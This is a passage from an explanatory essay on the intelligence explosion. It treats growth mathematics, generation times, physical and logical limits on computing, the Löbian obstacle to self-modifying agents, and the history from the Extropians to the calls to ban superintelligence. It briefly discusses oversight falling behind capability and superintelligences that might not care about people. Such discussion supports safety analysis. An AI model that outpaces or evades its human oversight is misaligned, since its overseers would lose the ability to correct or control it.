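The standard equation, dA/dt = kA^p, is only one possible rule for growth. Ord replaces it with a general rule, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth when capability is A. At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives the time needed to pass every finite level:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

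A becomes infinite at time T if the integral is finite, but stays finite at every date if the integral is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to be positive at every level of A, since otherwise growth would stop before A became infinite.

The table applies the condition to two rules, both starting at A = 2.

| Rise in A | Time if dA/dt = A² | Time if dA/dt = A ln A |
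|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.063 | 0.29 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| All later doublings together | 0.031 | infinite |

If A grows at a rate of A², the doubling times add up to 0.5, so A reaches infinity after 0.5 units of time. If it grows at a rate of A ln A, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units of time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, although a thousand doublings take 6.9 units of time and a million take 13.8. Growth is still superexponential, because the percentage growth rate, ln A, keeps rising.

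Ord thinks A ln A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had defended the same form. But a little duplicated effort could push growth out of the narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity. If continuous equations were all that mattered, Ord would consider this range little more than a footnote.

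The blow-up condition covers every level of A up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether it holds. Suppose that f(A) = A until A reaches a trillion, and A²/1,000,000,000,000 after that. If A starts at 1, it grows exponentially for 27.6 units of time and becomes infinite one unit later. Conversely, if growth is hyperbolic up to a trillion and exponential afterwards, A never becomes infinite in finite time.

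If Ord's pattern of 10, 20 and 30 percent monthly growth continued, the growth rate would be proportional to the square root of ln A. This rises even more slowly than the ln A in the table, so A would stay finite. But monthly readings of 10, 15 and 30 percent would fit a hyperbola that becomes infinite one month after the last reading. An error of five percentage points in the second reading is therefore enough to mistake one pattern for the other.

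Real data are at least as ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and a shallower one for other models. Several accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the study could not determine the form of growth.

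### Improvement in rounds

Each AI system must be built before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the time one cycle of this loop takes the generation time. It varies enormously with the kind of improvement. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds.

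If capability A starts at 1 and grows continuously at the rate dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one year. If it instead grows in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, it goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and then about 10.7 trillion after six years. A is still finite at every date, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit before any date. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never take less than some fixed time, such as a day or a second.

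Infinity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Both conditions are necessary. A finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, and infinitely many gains can too, as in Chalmers's example, where each gain is half the one before. Together the conditions are sufficient, because all the rounds finish by a definite date and A passes every finite level before then.

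Ord gives two extreme cases that show how little the size of the gains matters. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes through 2, 8 and 2,048 and has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years and one month. But the round lengths add up to infinity, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period (about 12,000 in the first ten years and about 272 million in the first twenty), and A is always finite.

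In the other case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years, but their total gain has no limit, so A becomes infinite at that point. A year beforehand, A has risen by only about 460, and with one second left it has risen by about 2,200. For a century, this loop is far weaker than the previous one, which never reaches infinity.

A short doubling time is not enough to meet the theorem's first condition. In the example with yearly rounds, the sixth round multiplies A by more than three million. That is almost 22 doublings, or one every 17 days, but the round still takes a year. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of recursive self-improvement, similarly warns that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

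### How short can a round get?

Researchers can shorten some rounds of the feedback loop. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considered training runs, which then took about three months. Doubling training efficiency can produce a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Davidson estimated that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast. Using one more doubling to halve the training time raises the number to six, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

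Retraining has a larger effect if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training still takes months. In a simple model that starts with a 100-day training run, Davidson found that retraining increased the time to reach infinity from about five months to about 16. With a 30-day run at the start, the time with retraining was about ten months.

The halving cannot continue forever. Twenty halvings would cut a 90-day run to about seven seconds, and engineers would have to spread the work over enough chips. Ord thinks every important loop probably has a minimum length. Scaffolds can change in seconds, but they are a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so repeatedly redesigning them would soon stop helping unless the model itself improved. Ord therefore thinks growth can be superexponential for a while without heading for infinity, and he regards this as the default for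 a feedback loop that runs in rounds.

Davidson's figures suggest that software efficiency might well hit a ceiling before the minimum training time stops the acceleration. At six doublings of efficiency for each halving of the training time, getting from 90 days to one day would take about 39 doublings, which would make software some 500 billion times as efficient.

### Infinity in the measure or in the machine

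Whether growth counts as superexponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so if a program gains 100 Elo points a year, it is equally correct to call its improvement linear, based on its rating, or exponential, based on its odds against a fixed opponent, which rise 78 percent a year.

Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the choice of scale. If the odds follow the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), their natural logarithm grows much more slowly. It is only 6.9 when the odds reach 1,000, but it also becomes infinite at t = 1. Ord shows that two measures always reach infinity at the same time if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Researchers can test for an approaching infinity with either of two such measures, without deciding which scale is the natural one.

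Other pairs of measures give conflicting results. Suppose an AI system fails on 10 percent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with p = 2, and it describes the same machine as the straight line beside it. Nothing impossible happens in month ten. Ord compares this to a mistake in the early theory of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used. They call this a coordinate singularity. The one at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, because no change of coordinates removes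 it. (The term has a different meaning in the branch of mathematics that Ulam's phrase recalls.)

The distinction affects METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kind of computer work in the test. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder work with less computing.

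A system's efficiency could also reach infinity without making it a superintelligence. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might not produce good judgement in fields that have no automatic way to check answers.

### Ord's phases of an explosion

If rounds have a minimum length and each brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its old pace.
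1. AI systems take over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is superexponential.
2. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose that each round doubles A. The first round takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, A would become infinite after exactly ten years. With it, the rounds stop getting shorter after about nine years and two months, when A is about 17 million times its original size. A then doubles every month and is about nine billion times its original size at the ten-year mark.

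The phases depend on Ord's assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round brought the same absolute gain instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear. If gains shrank fast enough, A could level off before rounds became very short.

### A date with a distribution

An equation with fixed inputs gives a single date when A becomes infinite. In October 2026 Li and colleagues replaced steady progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times, like decays in a radioactive sample. Each idea multiplies A by a certain factor, and ideas arrive faster as A rises. A still becomes infinite if and only if r is above 1, but the date is random.

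Using the central estimates from Chan and colleagues, with software initially improving at a rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, they calculated these dates:

| Effect of each idea on A | Average date of infinity | 90 percent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically none |
| Raises it 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
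| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

Luck affects the date much more when progress comes from a few large ideas than from many small ones, whose effects average out and leave the date nearly fixed. Nobody has measured how large the typical idea is. The model also assumes that ideas always help and arrive independently, and that computing power and data never run short.

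As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in absolute terms but stays just as large relative to the time left, because after each idea the process starts again as a faster copy of itself. If each idea doubles A, the remaining time has a 90 percent range of about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. If the next doubling is expected to take a month, infinity is probably two to seven months away, and if it is expected to take a day, two to seven days.

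Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to reach that probability.

Waiting for proof of acceleration also uses up much of the time available. In one calculation, an ideal observer sees every idea, knows the initial pace and has to tell steady growth from this particular acceleration with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. If each idea raises A by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 ideas, which takes about seven months and leaves about ten. If each idea doubles A, nine are enough, but they take over 17 months and leave less than two on average. Real observers would do worse because they know much less.

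Uncertainty about the returns to research widens the range of dates further. Li and colleagues used an illustrative range of values for r, based on one of the published estimates. Among the cases with r above 1, the median time to reach infinity was about 17 months, but 15 percent took more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. The average time was infinite because r can be so close to 1 that infinity is almost arbitrarily far away, so the median is a much safer summary.

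### Very fast but finite

Li and colleagues also added a fixed delay to their continuous model between finding an improvement and using it. With this delay, however short, A cannot become infinite. If the delay is three months, for example, the AI labour available during any three months depends only on improvements found before they began. Progress in those months is therefore finite, which keeps the labour finite in the next three, and so on. The proof covers only models in which every improvement is delayed, so it would not apply if some, such as better prompts, took effect immediately.

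Growth is still fast with a delay. With a three-month delay and the same estimate of r, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, A could go from a thousand to a million in 6.4 months and to a trillion in the next 6.4. With a one-week delay, each step would take about 15 days.

For most practical purposes, then, it matters little whether the curve would reach infinity. Ord points out that making research ten times as fast, even without further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year, and that this could be dangerous enough. People would have a tenth as long to test each new system and respond to what they found.

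Safety work might not keep up even if growth were slower. Li and colleagues show that moving a growing share of AI labour from capability research to oversight could slow growth towards infinity to exponential growth. On the central estimates, the share would have to be 47 percent when capability was ten times today's level and 85 percent when it was a thousand times. But they also construct a case where growth is only exponential and the share devoted to oversight approaches 100 percent, yet oversight keeps falling further behind capability because it is harder to improve.

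The mathematics is more useful for deciding what to measure. A company's figures for software efficiency may show how much each round achieves, but not how long a round takes or how much shorter it could become. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A fall from six months to three would halve the time available to examine one generation before it helped to build the next, though it would not show that the loop would reach infinity.

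## Physical and logical limits on intelligence

If an intelligence explosion ends at a ceiling, its importance depends on how high that ceiling is. Ord lists six things that could set it: the nature of intelligence, the matter and energy within reach, silicon chips, neural networks, the supply of training data, and flaws in the AI system that starts the process. An explosion stops at the lowest of these limits, which could be far below the highest. Nobody knows how to calculate the limits set by neural networks or training data, but physicists have calculated some limits on computing, and logicians have proved some limits on reasoning.

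### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so that two possible states become one. Physics does not let the difference between the two states simply disappear. It usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum amount per bit is

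k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased, that power would allow about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. The table compares this limit with two estimates of the brain's computing power and with a 2026 AI chip, which performs roughly 10 trillion low-precision operations per joule. A single operation may erase many bits, so one row uses a figure of a thousand bits per operation.

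| What runs on 20 watts | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, Moravec's 1998 estimate | 10^14 |
| AI chip of 2026 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| Brain, Kurzweil's estimate | 2 × 10^16 |
| Machine at Landauer's minimum, 1,000 bits erased per operation | 7 × 10^18 |
| Machine at Landauer's minimum, one bit erased per operation | 7 × 10^21 |

Even with a thousand erasures per operation, a machine could do 350 times as much computing as a brain on the same power by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed, and 70,000 times as much by Moravec's. The brain could be closer to the limit than these figures suggest if neurons do much of their computing at the level of single molecules. But a machine could also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A large power station produces about a gigawatt, enough for 50 million brains.

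Physics therefore leaves a lot of room above the human level, but people may not be able to use it. Landauer's minimum is a limit on heat and does not show how to build a chip that reaches it. Today's chips use about 35 million times that minimum for each operation. More computing may also bring only modest gains in intelligence. A 350-fold increase is only about eight and a half doublings, and in Thorstad's examples each doubling brought a roughly fixed improvement.

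Landauer's minimum heat release applies only to erasing information. The physicist Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release this much heat. This was wrong, because an operation that can be undone, such as swapping 0 and 1, need not release any. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible operations. In practice, computers make errors, and correcting them requires erasing the wrong bits, which releases heat.

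### The fastest possible kilogram

Reversible computers would still have a maximum speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and uses all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), and found a limit of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower, so the total speed stays the same.

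Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle.

The ultimate laptop would be impractical. It would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 590 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

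Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations a second if most of its atomic nuclei each stored a bit. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Without reversible computing, heat would stop the machine long before it reached that speed.

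The exact height of these limits matters less for a forecast than one might expect. Suppose that a kilogram of AI hardware now does 10^16 operations a second. Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter is then about 80 doublings away, and his limit for the ultimate laptop about 115. At one doubling every two years, hardware would reach them in about 160 and 230 years. In the simple version of Solomonoff's model, where all the doublings fit into four years, it would reach both within that time.

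### Signals in a large mind

Adding matter gives a machine more memory and processors, but signals then take longer to cross it. Nothing travels faster than the speed of light, c, so a signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R.

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine that thought at human speed could therefore be 450 kilometres wide and still have signals cross it as quickly as they cross a brain. One that thought a million times faster would have to be less than half a metre wide to keep its signal delays as short relative to its thoughts. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take about 43 milliseconds to cross a machine as wide as the Earth, and about 17 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit.

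A very large machine could still be useful if its parts worked mostly on their own and exchanged results occasionally. It would then be more like a collective superintelligence than a single mind. Signal delays would also constrain the ultimate laptop. Lloyd calculates that each of its bits could flip about ten billion times in the time a signal takes to cross the machine.

The speed of light also limits growth through expansion. Ord points out that growth beyond the solar system would be cubic, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of time. If a civilization spreads in all directions at a constant speed, its resources grow at a rate of 3/t a year after t years, which is 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Because this rate keeps falling, expansion alone cannot sustain exponential growth, let alone hyperbolic growth.

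### Can a program build something more complex than itself?

Some critics think logic would stop self-improvement well before physics did. One argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose a program with no input writes its own successor, which writes another, and so on. Anyone who has the first program can produce the nth generation by running it and stopping at the right point. The only extra information they need is the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. The millionth generation can therefore be at most about 20 bits more complex than the first, apart from a small constant. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports Matt Mahoney's proof of such a limit and takes it to mean that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

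Some versions of the argument go further and claim that no machine can build one more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in a mailing-list post quoted in *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe 2008). Each machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own. Only finitely many machines are at least as simple as the first, so some of its descendants must be more complex.

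Model 1,000,000 is no cleverer than model 1, however, which suggests a better objection, that complexity is different from capability. *Complexity and Intelligence* observes that anything can become more complex by taking in random bits, which won't make it better at mathematics. Capability can also rise with almost no increase in complexity. The essay describes a hypothetical short program that runs an evolutionary tournament among 10^44 simulated organisms and prints the winner. The winner might be extremely capable, but it is no more complex than the program that specifies the tournament.

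In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played against itself for some hours, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. If the random numbers used in training had come from a short formula, the trained program would have been hardly more complex than the program that trained it.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* mentions a theorem that a defender of the argument can appeal to. Under this theorem, a program that can eventually predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. This limit applies only to perfect performance over an enormous class of problems, and real programs are so far below it that they have plenty of room to improve.

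The argument also ignores time. Yampolskiy gives an informal proof that any agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the new one. By that reasoning, *Complexity and Intelligence* jokes, Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. A reply in the *Contra Anton* discussion grants that a machine could in principle simulate any successor it can build, but points out that the successor might run much faster than the simulation. If the simulation would take a thousand years to solve a problem and the successor takes a day, building the successor is an improvement.

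### What has to come from outside

A closed system has a more serious problem when it needs facts about the world. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the outside world. A machine that had never received any information about a town could not work out its street names through more computation.

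Zenil and colleagues focus mainly on language models that train on their own output. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly. A successor that perfectly imitates all its answers will also be right 60 percent of the time. The successor can do better if a proof checker removes the wrong answers before training, because the checker provides a standard of correctness that does not depend on the model.

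Improvement can continue even if the share of outside information shrinks over time. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model in which each generation is a mixture of its predecessor and the real world. If the real world contributes 1/2 of the first mixture, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, the error falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of its original size and approaches zero. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the error never falls below about 29 percent of its original size.

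Self-improvement often stalls in practice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly, and cites evidence that language models often do worse after revising their own reasoning without outside feedback. The paper suggests that sustained improvement may require a system to pass some threshold of complexity, but this is still a hypothesis. Yampolskiy gives the simpler example of a compiler that makes programs run faster. Applied to itself, it might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, then stop improving, because it runs the same methods more quickly without finding new ones.

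None of this requires people to stay involved. Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that needs no human help from one that is cut off from the world. An AI system that ran its own laboratory could work without people and still discover that it was wrong.

### Proof before every change

A self-improving program could avoid harmful changes by requiring a proof that each one is beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such a program. It starts with a method for solving problems, a formal statement of its goal, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows of its environment. It then works as follows:

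1. One part of the program carries on with the task while another searches for possible rewrites and proofs about them.
2. The search continues until it finds a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than leaving the program as it is.
3. The program makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

The second step also compares the rewrite with waiting for a better one. A change that passes is therefore the best available given the axioms and the program's resources, not just the first improvement the program found.

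The Gödel machine cannot make an improvement unless it can prove that the change is useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these could include statements that a particular rewrite is useful. Many proofs that do exist would take too long to find. Schmidhuber is not worried about this limit, arguing that humans can't do much without a proof either. His argument is unconvincing because engineers regularly adopt unproven changes that have done well in tests.

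Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, places a further limit on formal systems. It states that a formal system T capable of arithmetic can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this for every statement, because if it could prove it for 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1.

Suppose a machine acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and it is designing a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. The machine cannot predict everything its successor will do, so T would have to prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out. The machine could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation's system would have to be weaker than the last. If the first machine had ten extra axioms and each generation had to give one up, none would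 be left after ten generations.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and found technical ways around it, though they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which could mean allowing a machine to rewrite only certain parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle and offers two that avoid it.

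Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents that deal in probabilities do not face the obstacle in this form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation. It considers an agent that chooses a plan for every situation before it receives any evidence, and assumes that the agent's success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes self-modification then has the same outward behaviour as some plan without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. The paper calls this result unsatisfying because the agent has already made all its choices and never has to trust a later self that it cannot predict.

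Intelligence can still grow despite the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. A company that tests its new models and releases the best one needs no proof, and neither does an AI system that does the same. But neither has a guarantee that the successor will keep its predecessor's goals, so the theorem is more of a problem for safety than for the speed of improvement.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved their "no free lunch" theorems, which show that any two search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided that neither tries the same option twice. Similar theorems apply to prediction. Superintelligence would be impossible if these theorems meant that nothing could be better than humans at solving problems in general.

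A small example shows why the theorems hold. There are eight possible sequences of three bits. One rule predicts that the third bit will repeat the second, and another predicts that it will differ. Each is right for four of the eight sequences. No other rule would do better, because the first two bits give no information about the third when all eight sequences count equally.

Our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Almost all possible bit sequences have no pattern. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, so an average over all of them is mostly an average over noise. If bits usually repeated, a predictor that expected repeats would do better, and anyone who watched for a while could discover this. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to humans and mice too, yet humans are better than mice at many problems that actually arise.

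Yampolskiy uses the theorems to make a narrower argument, that a search through all possible minds would be hopeless without information to guide it. But AI researchers do have such information, including working AI systems, human brains and decades of results. The remaining objection is that no mind can be better at literally everything, but the usual definitions of superintelligence do not require that.

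### Problems that stay hard

Some problems would remain hard even for the most intelligent mind possible. Ord mentions chaotic systems, which are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate by about 40. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors grow faster than large ones, so forecasts may be limited to a few weeks however accurate the measurements are. A superintelligence could not forecast next year's storms day by day, though it could still choose plans that worked in any weather, or it might learn to influence the weather.

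Other problems have too many possible answers to check. With n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n combinations. A machine that checked 10^16 combinations a second could check every combination for 78 choices in a year. The ultimate laptop, checking one combination per operation for the present age of the universe, could cover only 227 choices. Better judgement can shorten the work, as in the search for a proof, and good approximations are often easy to find. But most computer scientists believe that many such problems have no method that is fast in every case, though nobody has proved it. Some problems are impossible. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Even a perfect chess player will normally lose to a competent opponent after starting without a queen.

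Experiments also take time. Suppose that one of 1,000 theories about a disease is true, and that each test takes a year. A researcher who tested one theory at a time would need about 500 years on average. A much better researcher might design tests that each ruled out half the remaining theories, and would finish in about ten years. An even better one might find ten tests that could all run at once, and would finish in one year. No researcher, however intelligent, could finish sooner unless there were a quicker test or the existing data already contained the answer.

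## How the ideas moved from a small movement to laboratories and governments

No institution supported these ideas for most of their history. Good, Solomonoff and Vinge speculated about them while pursuing other careers. The first organized followers were the Extropians, a small group of technological optimists based mainly in California. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute soon afterwards. Its members wanted to use science to overcome limits on human life span and intelligence. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' mailing list long before the subject had any academic standing.

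In 1991 the Extropian Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky later narrowed its meaning, as LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* recounts. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that a Singularitarian had to think that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable, work towards it, and accept the same fate as everyone else. Someone who expected that the first group to build AI would control the universe could qualify only if they were willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it.

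Yudkowsky, who was twenty, also set out a strategy in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He argued that nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, was most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a self-improving AI had to arrive first. He set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005. He proposed a non-profit institute that would begin with one or two full-time developers and later raise money from Silicon Valley millionaires. He expected governments to interfere, and wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI development and evade it if it passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China.

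### From hastening to safety

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Yudkowsky had been sure that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely ethical, but within about eight months he began to doubt that high intelligence would automatically make a machine benevolent. In a 2001 revision of his principles, he considered a future in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of people and break them up "into spare atoms".

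This doubt also undermined the case for building AI quickly, which assumed that AI would prevent a catastrophe. If AI might itself cause one, there was nothing to gain by building it before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky turned to what he called friendly AI, the problem of giving a machine goals that would keep it benevolent.

The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013. By 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and they shifted their effort towards policy and public persuasion. In 2025 Yudkowsky, who had once planned to evade AI regulation, called for an international halt to AI development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the institute's president.

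### Summits, courses and investors

In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference held every year until 2012. Its speakers included doubters such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis also founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. Despite their similar names, the university taught executives and entrepreneurs about accelerating technological change, while the Singularity Institute worried about an intelligence explosion. At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to the university.

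The Summits probably mattered most for the introductions they made possible. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had devised the measure of universal intelligence with Marcus Hutter, both spoke at the 2010 Summit. They met Thiel through it, and he became one of the first investors in their new company, DeepMind. In 2023 Sam Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. For any of this to happen, a few rich people only had to find the idea of an intelligence explosion plausible enough to back.

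Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by a university press in 2014 when he was an Oxford professor, brought the ideas to a much wider public. Elon Musk recommended the book and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Musk, Stephen Hawking and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on how to avoid the pitfalls of AI. Many researchers were unmoved. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

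It is hard to say how much of the growing interest was due to Bostrom's book. Neural networks had been improving rapidly since 2012, and Google bought DeepMind months before the book came out, so interest would have grown anyway. Bostrom probably made the subject respectable. He gave a careful account of what might go wrong, but little new evidence that it would happen soon.

### Superintelligence as a stated aim

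Teams and companies then began to be named after superintelligence. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligent systems, and broke it up less than a year later. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead it, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team the same year. These names indicate what the companies want investors and recruits to think they are building, but they are poor evidence of how close anyone is to building it.

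Company leaders also asked for rules. In a 2023 statement, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, suggested an international agency for superintelligence and a possible limit on how much capabilities could grow each year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted the public to decide the limits democratically. All of OpenAI's products at the time were far below the level of superintelligence, and the three warned against applying similar standards to such technology.

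On 22 October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute released a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the ban to last until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI.

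The organizers have defined what they want to ban in two ways. The text above the statement refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin says "most". A machine that significantly outperformed everyone on 60 percent of tasks would meet only the second definition, so lawmakers would have to choose between them.

The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In it, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure appears to count everyone outside the 5 percent, including people with other views or none. The 64 percent is a better measure of support for the statement.

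### Warnings from inside the companies

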